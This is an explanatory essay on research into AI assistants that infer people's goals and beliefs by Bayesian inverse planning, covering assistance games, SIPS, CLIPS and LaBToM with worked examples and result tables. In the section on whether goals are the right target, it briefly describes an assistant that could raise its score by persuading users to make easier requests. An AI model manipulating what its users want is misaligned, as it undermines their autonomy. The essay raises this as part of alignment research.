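# Lance Ying's case for aligning AI by modelling human goals and beliefs

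## The argument and its origins, up to 2022

Lance Ying is a doctoral researcher at Harvard and MIT who studies how people understand one another and tries to build that ability into machines. He and his collaborators have built AI assistants based on the claim that an assistant should keep an explicit probability distribution over what a person wants and believes, and act on it. For example, if someone in a kitchen takes down a mug, the assistant might assign a 60 per cent probability to their wanting tea and 40 per cent to coffee. It can boil water at once, since both drinks need it, and ask before opening the tea. A programmer can read these probabilities and trace which observation changed them.

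Ying's approach draws on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to someone and predict their actions from them. The approach is model-based, meaning the machine uses an explicit model of the world and of the person. The usual alternative today is an end-to-end language model, a neural network trained to go straight from input to answer without a separate model of the person.

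### Who makes the case

On his website, Ying writes about human-like intelligence, social cognition and assistants that collaborate with people. He lists a robot sous-chef for the restaurant he hopes to have as a long-term aim. He comes closest to the language of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, on the website of the Gershman Lab, which one of his two advisers runs. There he writes that he hopes to inform the design of "human-compatible cooperative agents". Neither page contains an argument about safety.

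That argument comes from Ying's collaborator Tan Zhi Xuan, who publishes as Zhi-Xuan and did the work as a doctoral student at MIT. In *Research Statement* (2024), Zhi-Xuan objected that assistants built on language models make up answers and take unsafe actions without the user's approval. Zhi-Xuan proposed instead an assistant that keeps coherent models of the world and the user. It can stay uncertain about the user's goal while evidence is limited, and can construct plans with correctness guarantees. It still uses language models to interpret what people say. The guarantees cover only the step from goal to plan, and only as far as the assistant's model of the world is accurate, so they cannot show that the assistant has inferred the right goal.

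Xuan also made a broader argument in *Beyond Preference Alignment*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They criticised the idea of aligning AI to preferences and proposed systems that fill particular roles under norms set by social consensus.

Joshua Tenenbaum, Ying's other adviser, makes the wider case against relying on language models alone. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that intelligence starts with the capacity to model a changing world and choose actions in it, which mice and prelinguistic infants have. He thinks language extends a mind that can already reason, so the AI industry has the order backwards when it trains on language and hopes that reasoning will follow. He would use language models to translate sentences into probabilistic programs, which are pieces of code that describe a situation and its uncertainties, and leave the reasoning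 to those programs. In one test, his group had a language model turn written descriptions of block towers into simulation code. The simulations predicted people's judgements about which blocks would fall almost as well as an earlier model that used pictures.

As evidence that scaling leaves gaps, Tenenbaum cites OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 had a perfect score on a hard American school mathematics contest but scored less than 75 per cent on one for third and fourth graders. Such results soon go out of date, but the essay's positive proposal does not depend on them. Tenenbaum concedes a weakness in the proposal: in every domain where the proposed models predict people well, cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code by hand. He argues for the proposal on grounds of efficiency, robustness and a better understanding of the mind, and makes no safety argument.

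### Working backwards from actions to goals

The technical core is older than any of these statements. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, began with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she is erratic, or has changed her mind, or has just posted a letter and is off to her next errand. Baker and colleagues proposed that observers choose among such explanations by running a model of planning in reverse. Inverse planning, as they called it, means inferring the goals or beliefs that best explain someone's actions, assuming that the person plans roughly rationally. Bayes' rule does the reversing:

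P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each goal before the person acts. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would act as this one did. Multiplying the two for every candidate goal and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the person's actions.

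The likelihood needs a theory of how people act. The standard choice treats them as Boltzmann-rational, choosing cheaper actions with exponentially higher probability, so that mistakes are possible but costly ones are rare:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of action) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions

"Cost" here means the total expected cost of reaching the goal if the person takes that action now and plans well afterwards. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At zero they act at random, and as β grows their choices get closer to perfect.

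For example, a woman stands in the middle of a corridor, with a café three steps to her left and a library three steps to her right. If she wants the café, she can reach it in 3 steps by going left, or in 5 if she first takes a step right and has to come back. With β = 1, she steps left with probability 0.88 if she wants the café and 0.12 if she wants the library. An observer who starts from even odds would therefore put the probability that she wants the café at 88 per cent after one step left and 98 per cent after two. With β = 0.25, the first step raises it only to 62 per cent, because a careless walker's steps are weaker evidence.

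Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched dots, described to them as aliens, move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. While a path led equally well to two goals, they rated both about equally likely, but a single step past the obstacle was enough for them to decide between the two. The version of inverse planning that best matched these ratings allowed the alien to change its goal along the way. It matched them better than a simple rule that infers the goal from the latest movement.

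### From watching to helping

Machine-learning researchers had been working on a closely related problem called inverse reinforcement learning, which involves inferring the reward function that someone's behaviour appears to maximise. A reward function gives a number to every situation or action, so it can express trade-offs that a short list of goals cannot. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so one demonstration is rarely enough to identify the right one.

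*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explained why it is not enough for a machine to learn a person's reward function and maximise it. A robot that watches someone in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising reward for the human. A harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning treats people as if they acted efficiently and alone, whereas someone who knows that a robot is learning will slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee is.

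Their solution was the assistance game, a cooperative game in which the human knows the goal, the robot does not, and both are scored on how well they achieve it. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state of the world s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human observes θ, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over it and must learn the rest from what the human does.

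One of their examples shows why teaching helps. A person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Let θ be the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple, and suppose θ = 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples infers a strong preference for them and makes 90, worth 45.9, instead of 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the game's optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

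Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its own probability distribution over θ. This gives Ying and Xuan's central claim some mathematical support. The proof assumes that the human and robot can agree on their strategies beforehand, which the researchers call infeasible in reality. Finding those strategies also took a great deal of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational.

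| | What the machine infers | From how much data | Does the machine act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | A goal or belief, usually from a short list | Part of a single path, with an update after each action | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A reward function | Whole demonstrations, often in several settings | Not while it learns |
| Assistance game | The human's reward parameters | A continuing interaction, in which the human may teach | Yes, for the human's benefit |

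Inverse reinforcement learning, inverse planning and assistance games overlap. Inverse reinforcement learning is the same as inverse planning when the possible goals form a short list and the only reward is for reaching the right one. The CLIPS assistant, whose development Xuan and Ying led together in 2024, infers goals by inverse planning and then acts to help, as in an assistance game.

In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool. He thought that building a current system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because available methods of Bayesian inference could not track the right kinds of uncertainty in a system capable enough to be dangerous.

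### Planning only a few steps ahead

Inference was already a bottleneck in toy problems. To find the likelihood of an action, the standard methods first compute the best path from every state to every candidate goal. Most of these experiments used Doors, Keys and Gems, a grid puzzle in which a player collects single-use keys to open doors and reach a gem. The puzzle has around 100,000 states.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, avoided most of this computation by changing the assumption about how people plan. Their simulated person plans a few steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. A random budget limits how many states the person considers each time. The search is also noisy, so the person usually explores the most promising state next but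 sometimes explores a worse one.

Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), uses this model in reverse to infer goals from observed behaviour. It keeps a collection of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, SIPS extends only plans that have run out, so it never has to work out a complete plan for every goal. It then reweights every hypothesis by how well it predicted the observation. From time to time it discards weak hypotheses and copies strong ones, and it can bring back a discarded goal that becomes plausible again.

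The same assumption lets SIPS infer goals from plans that fail. For example, a player who wants the blue gem, which lies behind two doors, might get stuck by spending their only key on the nearer door when they should have fetched two others. A model that assumes full planning treats opening that door as evidence that the player doesn't want the blue gem, because it makes the gem unreachable. SIPS treats it as what a short-sighted player who wanted the gem would do. In a pilot study with eight people, SIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with human judgements (1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none), against 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning.

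The speed results are more mixed than later summaries suggest. The table compares SIPS with standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Accuracy is the share of cases in which the method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path.

| Puzzle | Candidate goals | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, IRL | Accuracy, SIPS | Accuracy, IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 2.55 | 0.16 | 67% | 92% |
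| Doors, Keys and Gems | 3 | 0.86 | 154 | 74% | 33% |
| Block Words | 5 | 4.15 | 63.6 | 91% | 56% |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 28.0 | 1,069 | 87% | 5% |

SIPS was about 180 times faster than inverse reinforcement learning in Doors, Keys and Gems, 38 times faster in Intrusion Detection and 15 times faster in Block Words. In Taxi, which has only 125 states, it was 16 times slower. Zhi-Xuan later summarised the advantage as 100 to 1,000 times, but on these averages only Doors, Keys and Gems falls in that range. In two of the puzzles, inverse reinforcement learning scored no better than chance because its calculations had not converged, so the speed ratios there compare SIPS with a method that had not found an answer. When the researchers let inverse reinforcement learning see the observed paths in advance, which no real assistant could do, it beat SIPS on this accuracy measure in all four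 puzzles and on speed in three.

The main test also favoured SIPS, because its own model of planning generated the imperfect paths. On paths from five human players, SIPS still ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in Doors, Keys and Gems and 73 per cent in Block Words. Xuan's statement gives a later speed of 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor, much faster than any speed in the 2020 results.

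### Telling goals from errors

The player who got stuck may instead have wanted to be shut out and planned it perfectly. The path would be the same either way, so no amount of watching can show which explanation is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this worry applies to the whole family of methods. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which converts rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

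The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together, and found that absurd explanations are among the shortest. For example, the person might want nothing and just behave this way, or might want to perform exactly the actions they perform. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation adds almost no length, but the result describes a person who hates what they seem to like and always plans badly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. The reversal result does not depend on this conjecture, and it is the most alarming finding for anyone designing an assistant.

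They concluded that breaking the tie requires a "normative assumption", a belief about what people tend to want, or how they tend to err, that cannot come from observation. They also noticed that people judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree. People must therefore share such assumptions, which cognitive scientists can try to measure.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, did this for three sorts of mistake. Their model has the form that an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann would need, though they do not cite that work. The model extends the SIPS planner so that a person may also briefly confuse the goal with a similar one, or slip while carrying out a sound plan. In Block Words, where a player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, someone aiming for "pear" might build "paer".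 Participants still inferred that the goal was "pear", and so did the full model. The Boltzmann-rational model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across all trials, the full model's inferences correlated with average human judgements at 0.87 in Doors, Keys and Gems (18 people) and 0.86 in Block Words (27 people). The researchers chose the model's settings to maximise those correlations, although it still did better than the other models under most other settings. However, simpler models did slightly better on slips of action in Doors, Keys and Gems, and in Block Words the Boltzmann-rational model did well on short-sighted plans, probably because the players corrected them within a move or two.

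This partly answers the theorem, though the theorem still holds. It shows that researchers can write down some of the assumptions people share about error, and that a machine using them interprets certain failures much as people do. But the only goals the model considered were the three gems, so it never had to reject the possibility that someone wanted to be locked out. Its three kinds of mistake also do not cover the biases that Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, such as an irrelevant number changing what people will pay for chocolate. And the assumptions may not hold in other cultures, since all the participants lived in the United States, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

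An assistant with the wrong theory of how people make mistakes could therefore be confidently wrong about what its user wants. With an explicit model, someone can at least find the faulty assumption. For example, the chance that a person slips while carrying out a plan is a single number in the code, 0.05 in both puzzles, and a programmer can change it.

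## 2023 to 2024: inferring goals from actions and instructions

SIPS and its predecessors infer a person's goal only from their actions. People who work together also talk, and a single request can rule out goals that an observer would need to see many moves to rule out. But requests are often vague. Someone who hears "Can you hold that door?" has to work out which door from where the speaker is heading. In 2023 and 2024, Ying and Xuan built two systems that combine what people do with what they say.

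### An observer who hears the instruction

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) starts with an outside observer who watches a human and a robot play a two-player version of Doors, Keys and Gems. The human wants one of four gems, and the robot can fetch keys and unlock doors. The human gives one instruction at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

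Their model treats the pair as a single agent with one goal and one plan, so it doesn't have to model what the robot believes about the human's goal, what the human believes about the robot's beliefs, and so on. The researchers admit this is a little odd, because two players who already share a plan have no reason to discuss it, but they defend it as an approximation that takes little computation.

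For each gem, the model finds the best joint plan and picks out the steps the robot would need to hear about. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, estimates how likely the human's sentence is as a description of those steps. The model then uses Bayes' rule to combine this estimate with the probability of each later move.

The researchers showed 20 animations to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instruction. Before anyone in the animation had moved, people who saw the instruction gave the true goal a probability of 0.51 on average, against 0.23 for those who didn't. By the end both groups were above 0.9, so the instruction helped mainly at the start. The model's inferences correlated at 0.965 with the judgements of people who saw the instruction. The correlation fell to 0.87 when the model ignored the instruction. The model's inferences could also go wrong if the human stood idle for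 a few extra turns.

### How CLIPS works

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) turned the observer into an assistant that acts, called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search).

CLIPS is an approximate way to play an assistance game. Solving the full game usually takes too much computation, so CLIPS assumes a particular model of how the human plans, acts and speaks. This leaves a planning problem for the assistant alone, in which the human's goal is hidden. The drawback is that the modelled human never teaches the assistant. In the earlier example with paperclips and staples, this human would make two staples and expect the robot to know the rest.

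For every possible goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan that covers the human's moves and the assistant's. It models the human as following this plan in a Boltzmann-rational way and expecting the assistant to do its share. The human's reliability is unknown, so CLIPS allows for 33 values of β. In the puzzles it also allows for four ways of counting effort, since some people would rather leave most of the work to the robot. Unlike SIPS, it does not assume that people plan only a few steps ahead.

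The human may also speak. To judge how well an instruction fits a plan, CLIPS runs the plan forward and keeps the steps worth mentioning, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. It then lists the commands that can be made from a few of those steps. A language model, given some examples of commands and their wordings, scores how likely each command is to be worded as the human's actual sentence. The language model only does this scoring and never chooses a goal or an action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used models that hadn't been further trained to follow instructions, because that training tends to make a model's probabilities overconfident.

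After each action or instruction, CLIPS reweights the goals:

new P(goal) ∝ old P(goal) × P(human's action | plan for goal) × P(instruction | plan for goal)

The last term applies only when the human speaks. To choose its own action, CLIPS calculates the cost of reaching each goal after each action it could take. It then averages each action's costs, weighted by the probabilities of the goals, and chooses the action with the lowest average.

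In an invented example with two red keys, the human wants either the yellow gem or the blue one, takes a step left, and says "Pass me the red key."

| | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of a step left | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Probability after the step | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Likelihood of "Pass me the red key" | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability after the instruction | 0.93 | 0.07 |
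| Cost if the assistant fetches key 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Cost if the assistant fetches key 2 | 3 | 8 |

After the step left, yellow's weight is 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 and blue's is 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135, so yellow's share of the total is 0.77. The instruction raises that share to 0.93 in the same way. Fetching key 2 then has an expected cost of 0.93 × 3 + 0.07 × 8, or about 3.4, compared with about 8.6 for key 1. The assistant fetches key 2, although the instruction didn't say which key to bring.

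The assistant would fetch key 2 whenever yellow's probability was above 0.45, even if blue was slightly more likely, because bringing the wrong key adds 6 steps if the human wants yellow and only 5 if they want blue. One of the test puzzles works similarly. The human asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two, and CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the likely gems. A version that picks one goal at random, weighted by probability, and helps with that goal alone opened the riskier door 66 per cent of the time.

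### Why the assistant ignores its own actions

In the 2023 work, an outside observer could learn from both players' moves. An assistant that did the same would wrongly treat its own choices as evidence about the human.

Suppose the assistant has waited for three turns because it doesn't yet know what to do. On each turn, it would wait with probability 0.9 under a joint plan for the green gem, which the human can reach alone, and 0.3 under a plan for the yellow gem, which the human needs help to reach. If the assistant counted its own waiting as evidence, each turn would triple the odds on green, raising them from even to 27 to 1 after three turns. The human might have done nothing to suggest green. The assistant would then conclude that the human doesn't need its help and keep waiting.

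Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found this error in earlier work on cooperation. The assistant had its own reasons for waiting, unrelated to the human's plan. CLIPS therefore uses the assistant's moves to track where everything is, but reweights the goals using only what the human does and says.

### What the tests showed

The researchers wrote 30 puzzle problems and 25 household problems. The household problems used VirtualHome, a simulated home in which the human might want to set a table, prepare a salad or stew, or put out drinks. In one, the human puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" Since there are three plates, the human probably wants three forks and three knives.

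They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the actions or only the instructions, and with a literal assistant that followed the instruction without considering the goal. On the puzzles, they also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and 100 people. Each person saw 15 puzzles, chose the gems the human might want, and said which keys or doors the robot should deal with. Plan lengths in the table are relative to CLIPS, and r is the correlation with people's judgements about the goal.

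| | True goal, puzzles | r, puzzles | Plan length, puzzles | True goal, household | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | – | – | – | – |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal assistant | – | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 | – | – | – |

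The "true goal" columns give the average probability each method assigned to the human's actual goal. No method could reach 1, because the goal was deliberately ambiguous in some problems. A random guess among the four gems in the puzzles would score 0.25, so GPT-4V did little better than chance.

CLIPS was better at choosing how to help than at identifying the goal. In the puzzles, 97 per cent of the keys and doors it chose were right, and it found 97 per cent of the right ones. People scored 83 and 85 per cent on these measures, and GPT-4V scored 39 and 37 per cent. In the household problems, CLIPS scored 87 and 100 per cent. An assistant can often help without knowing the goal, as long as the likely goals call for the same help.

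Instructions seem to matter much more than actions in these results partly because of how the test worked. An instruction is most valuable when the assistant must commit early, and in the main comparison the researchers froze each assistant's probabilities once the instruction had arrived, to match what the human raters saw. When they let the assistants keep learning, the actions-only version found 90 per cent of the right keys and doors in the puzzles, up from 40 per cent, and its plans were only 15 per cent longer than those of the original CLIPS. In the household problems its plans were shorter on average than those of CLIPS with continued learning (1.03 against 1.12), because in one problem CLIPS and the simulated human got stuck reacting to each other.

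### How much the tests establish

The plan lengths come from tests in which CLIPS helped only a simulated human. This human followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, and stopped cooperating only when the assistant's moves looked ten times more like random behaviour than like help. A real user might divide the work differently, change their mind or lose patience. The comparison with people's judgements is better evidence because the raters knew nothing about the model, but the researchers wrote the actions and instructions used in it.

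CLIPS inferred the wrong goal in only one puzzle, where the human had acted inefficiently. It assigned a high probability to the wrong gem and helped the human get that one. When CLIPS instead kept updating its inference as the human moved, it chose the right help in every puzzle.

The researchers also gave CLIPS an exact description of each scene in advance, along with a list of four gems or 6 to 12 household tasks and hand-written rules about which steps people mention. CLIPS checked every goal and every command in turn, which becomes impractical when the lists are long. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) gives the example of CLIPS hearing "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?" and inferring that the shared goal is to make pizza. The household tests had no such goal, and none of their instructions mentioned both partners' jobs.

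GPT-4V received much less information. It got the rules of the game, the instruction and only the last frame of the animation that people watched, with no solved examples. Many of its errors were visual, such as making up labels for objects and failing to notice which gems were behind which doors. Its reasoning about keys and doors was otherwise coherent, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that a strong language model might do much better with a written description of the scene. The test therefore doesn't distinguish a failure to understand people from a failure to read the picture. GPT-4V also dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

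### Knowing when to ask

The 2024 CLIPS system had no way to speak, so it could not plan to ask a question. *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025), an article from NUS Computing, where Xuan now works, nevertheless lists asking for clarification among the system's abilities. The article also gives CLIPS's accuracy as nearly 97 per cent, which matches its score for choosing help, not its score for inferring goals.

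Adding speech would not be enough, because CLIPS compares actions as if its uncertainty about the goal would disappear right after the next move. Its calculation therefore gives no value to learning more about the goal.

In the earlier example, the assistant could always fetch the right key at a cost of 3 if it knew the goal. Before the instruction, its best option has an expected cost of 4.2, so learning the goal by asking the human would save 1.2. After the instruction, it would save only 0.4. If interrupting the human costs as much as one step, the assistant should ask before the instruction but not after it.

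Later researchers built this comparison into their systems. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that asks a question only when the information it expects to gain outweighs the burden of interrupting. For example, if the human is making pasta and several dishes are still possible, it asks whether they want red or white sauce. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle to assistants in general.

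### Whether goals are the right target

CLIPS assumes that helping someone means finding out what they want and getting it for them as efficiently as possible. Xuan has since argued that this is the wrong aim for an assistant with a broad role. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticised what it calls the preferentist approach, which treats people's preferences as what AI systems should satisfy. The approach is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on this critique, reviewed 94 papers and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

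One of their objections is that preferences can be incomplete. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they risk poverty, and moving to a richer country without political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not see them as equally good. An assistant that gives each option a score has to rank them anyway, and may steer the person towards a choice they haven't made.

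Preferences also change, sometimes because people adapt to bad circumstances. An assistant that aims to satisfy them then has to decide which ones count, and it can't do that from the preferences alone. It may even have a reason to change them. If it earns a score for every request it satisfies, it can score higher by persuading its user to make easier requests. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that defining alignment as satisfying the preferences people express leaves no way to distinguish a system that respects its users from one that shapes what they want.

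Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as evidence about people's values, and propose aligning a system instead with the standards that fit its role, which the people affected should negotiate. They say a good assistant stays uncertain about what its user wants and leaves hard choices to the user. It also lets the user's values develop without manipulation, and refuses to harm other people. They think language-model companies already do something like this, since the people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless, not whether they personally like them.

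CLIPS meets the first of these standards but doesn't represent the others. It would fetch a key for someone who wanted to lock a housemate in. It has no incentive to change what its user wants, because its model treats the goal as fixed. For the same reason, it can't represent a user who changes their mind, although the version of inverse planning that best matched people's judgments in 2009 could.

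The critique also covers the Boltzmann-rational model of people, which treats their errors as random when real people make systematic ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead assume that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, as SIPS roughly does. They suggest that this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because it favours explanations in which people's behaviour makes sense over those that are merely short. This is still a normative assumption of the kind the theorem requires.

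Goal inference is still useful, because an assistant can't be helpful without some idea of what its user is trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite CLIPS as a possible theory-of-mind component for a larger system, in which CLIPS would estimate what the user wants and the standards for the assistant's role would govern how it responds. They concede that such a component may be unnecessary if training on human judgements of good assistance works well enough. They also accept that maximising a score is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one thing off against another. Fetching keys and setting tables are tasks of this kind, so their objection applies mainly to the general-purpose assistant that CLIPS might become part of.

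Some standards would be easy to add to an explicit model. On The Cognitive Revolution, Xuan gave the example of a household robot that must not bump into people or break fragile objects. Programmers can write such rules into the robot's model of the house, so the planner's guarantees cover them too. Standards for a general-purpose assistant are harder to write down, and people disagree about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on standards should still be easier than agreeing on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

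## 2024 to 2025: inferring beliefs and deciding what to tell people

Someone who walks to the wrong cupboard may want a plate but be mistaken about where the plates are. CLIPS can't represent this mistake because it assumes that the human knows where everything is. It would treat the walk as evidence that the person wants something in that cupboard, and might help them get it. A better assistant would tell them where the plates are, but to do that, it must infer beliefs as well as goals.

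A player's goals and beliefs are hard to separate. A player who opens box 3 might want the gem behind the blue door and think the blue key is in the box, or want a different gem and expect a red key. An observer has to consider them together and see which combinations fit the player's later moves.

### From a sentence to a probability

In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an observer of this kind, called LaBToM. It watches someone play a version of Doors, Keys and Gems in which closed boxes may contain keys, and judges how plausible a sentence about the player's beliefs is. Ying and Zhi-Xuan led the work jointly.

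A language model first translates the sentence into a formal one. A program then turns words such as "might" and "must" into conditions on the probability that the player gives to a claim:

| Word | Probability the player must give the claim |
|---|---|
| could, might | at least 0.20 |
| may | at least 0.30 |
| likely | at least 0.70 |
| believes | at least 0.75 |
| should | at least 0.80 |
| certain, must | at least 0.95 |

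"Knows" means that the player believes the claim and it is true.

The translator was a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, given 36 examples and restricted to grammatical formulas. It translated 91 per cent of the sentences correctly when it wrote in a formal language close to English and the program supplied the probability conditions, but only 42 per cent when it had to write those conditions itself.

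The second part of LaBToM is a model of the player, who has a goal and assigns probabilities to the possible contents of the boxes. When the player opens a box, the model removes every possibility that conflicts with what is inside. The player is Boltzmann-rational and averages the cost of each move over the possibilities that remain. LaBToM tries every combination of goal, starting belief and actual box contents, and reweights them all after each move. It then scores the sentence:

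score = P(moves | sentence true) ÷ [P(moves | sentence true) + P(moves | sentence false)]

If the player's moves have a probability of 0.08 when the sentence is true and 0.02 when it is false, the score is 0.8. If the moves are equally probable in both cases, the score is 0.5.

One of the sentences about a maze with three boxes is "The player thought that the blue key must be in box 3." LaBToM translates this as a claim that, at the start, the player gave a probability of at least 0.95 to the blue key being in box 3. From the sixth step to the ninth, the player walks away from box 1 and goes to look in box 3. Someone who thought the key might well be in box 1 would have had less reason to leave that box, so the sentence's score rises. Box 3 turns out to be empty, so the player was wrong, but the score stays high because the sentence is about what the player thought at the start.

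The score for another sentence, that the player now thinks the key is more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2, falls as the player walks to box 3. It rises again when the player leaves the empty box and walks past box 2 to box 1.

### How closely LaBToM matches people

The researchers made 20 of these scenarios and asked 42 people to write sentences about what the player believed at the start and at the end. After excluding eight writers and about a third of the remaining sentences, they had 469 sentences. For each scenario, they chose three plausible sentences about current beliefs and three about initial beliefs, then added two implausible sentences from other scenarios to each set. Another 94 people rated the sentences about current beliefs, and 104 rated those about initial beliefs. The table gives each method's correlation with the average ratings.

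| | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, best setup | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| LaBToM, player can't plan ahead | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best setup | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| LaBToM, player knows everything | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The last row uses the model from *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, an earlier study by Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024). They assumed that the player knew where every key was, which was true in that study's puzzles, and their model's correlation with the ratings of 100 people was 0.92. The same assumption made the model almost useless once players could be wrong.

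GPT-4o had more help than GPT-4V had in the CLIPS test. In its best setup it received a picture, a written account of what the player did and saw, and people's ratings of the other four sentences in the set. Replacing the picture with the kind of formal description that LaBToM uses made its answers worse, so trouble reading the picture doesn't fully explain the gap. GPT-4o often gave high ratings to sentences that people found implausible. The version tested was from May 2024, and later models may do much better.

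The 0.76 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the probability thresholds, and the β that sets how reliable the player is, to maximise the correlation with these same ratings. The fitting changed only two of the ten thresholds they had taken from earlier research on such words, raising "likely" from 0.60 to 0.70 and "uncertain" from 0.50 to 0.70. Even the worst-matching thresholds they found near the original values gave a correlation of 0.71. Fitting the thresholds for the two simplified models raised their correlations only to 0.47 and 0.12. With correct translations of every sentence, LaBToM had a correlation of 0.81.

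A further test used all 469 sentences and no ratings. LaBToM scored each sentence in the scenario it was written for, and again in the same maze with different moves. It gave the original scenario the higher score about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so 59 per cent of the time for current beliefs and 38 per cent for initial ones. Some sentences were plausible in both scenarios, so 100 per cent wasn't possible.

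LaBToM did badly on sentences about what the player knew at the start, where its correlation was only 0.31 even with correct translations. In one scenario, the player walks confidently past two boxes towards a third. LaBToM tends to count this as knowing what is in the third box, since the player seems sure and may well be right. People disagree, because the player hasn't looked yet. An assistant that used LaBToM's definition of knowledge could mistake a lucky guess for knowledge and decide that the person doesn't need to be told.

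### The cost of tracking beliefs

A belief here is a whole set of probabilities, so there are infinitely many. LaBToM makes the list finite by dividing the player's probability into three equal units and considering every way of distributing them over the possible worlds, where a world is one way of filling the boxes. With n worlds, the number of candidate beliefs is

n × (n + 1) × (n + 2) ÷ 6

LaBToM then has to combine each belief with each world that might be the real one and each of the four gems.

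| Possible worlds | Candidate beliefs | Combinations to track |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 120 |
| 6 | 56 | 1,344 |
| 9 | 165 | 5,940 |
| 20 | 1,540 | 123,200 |

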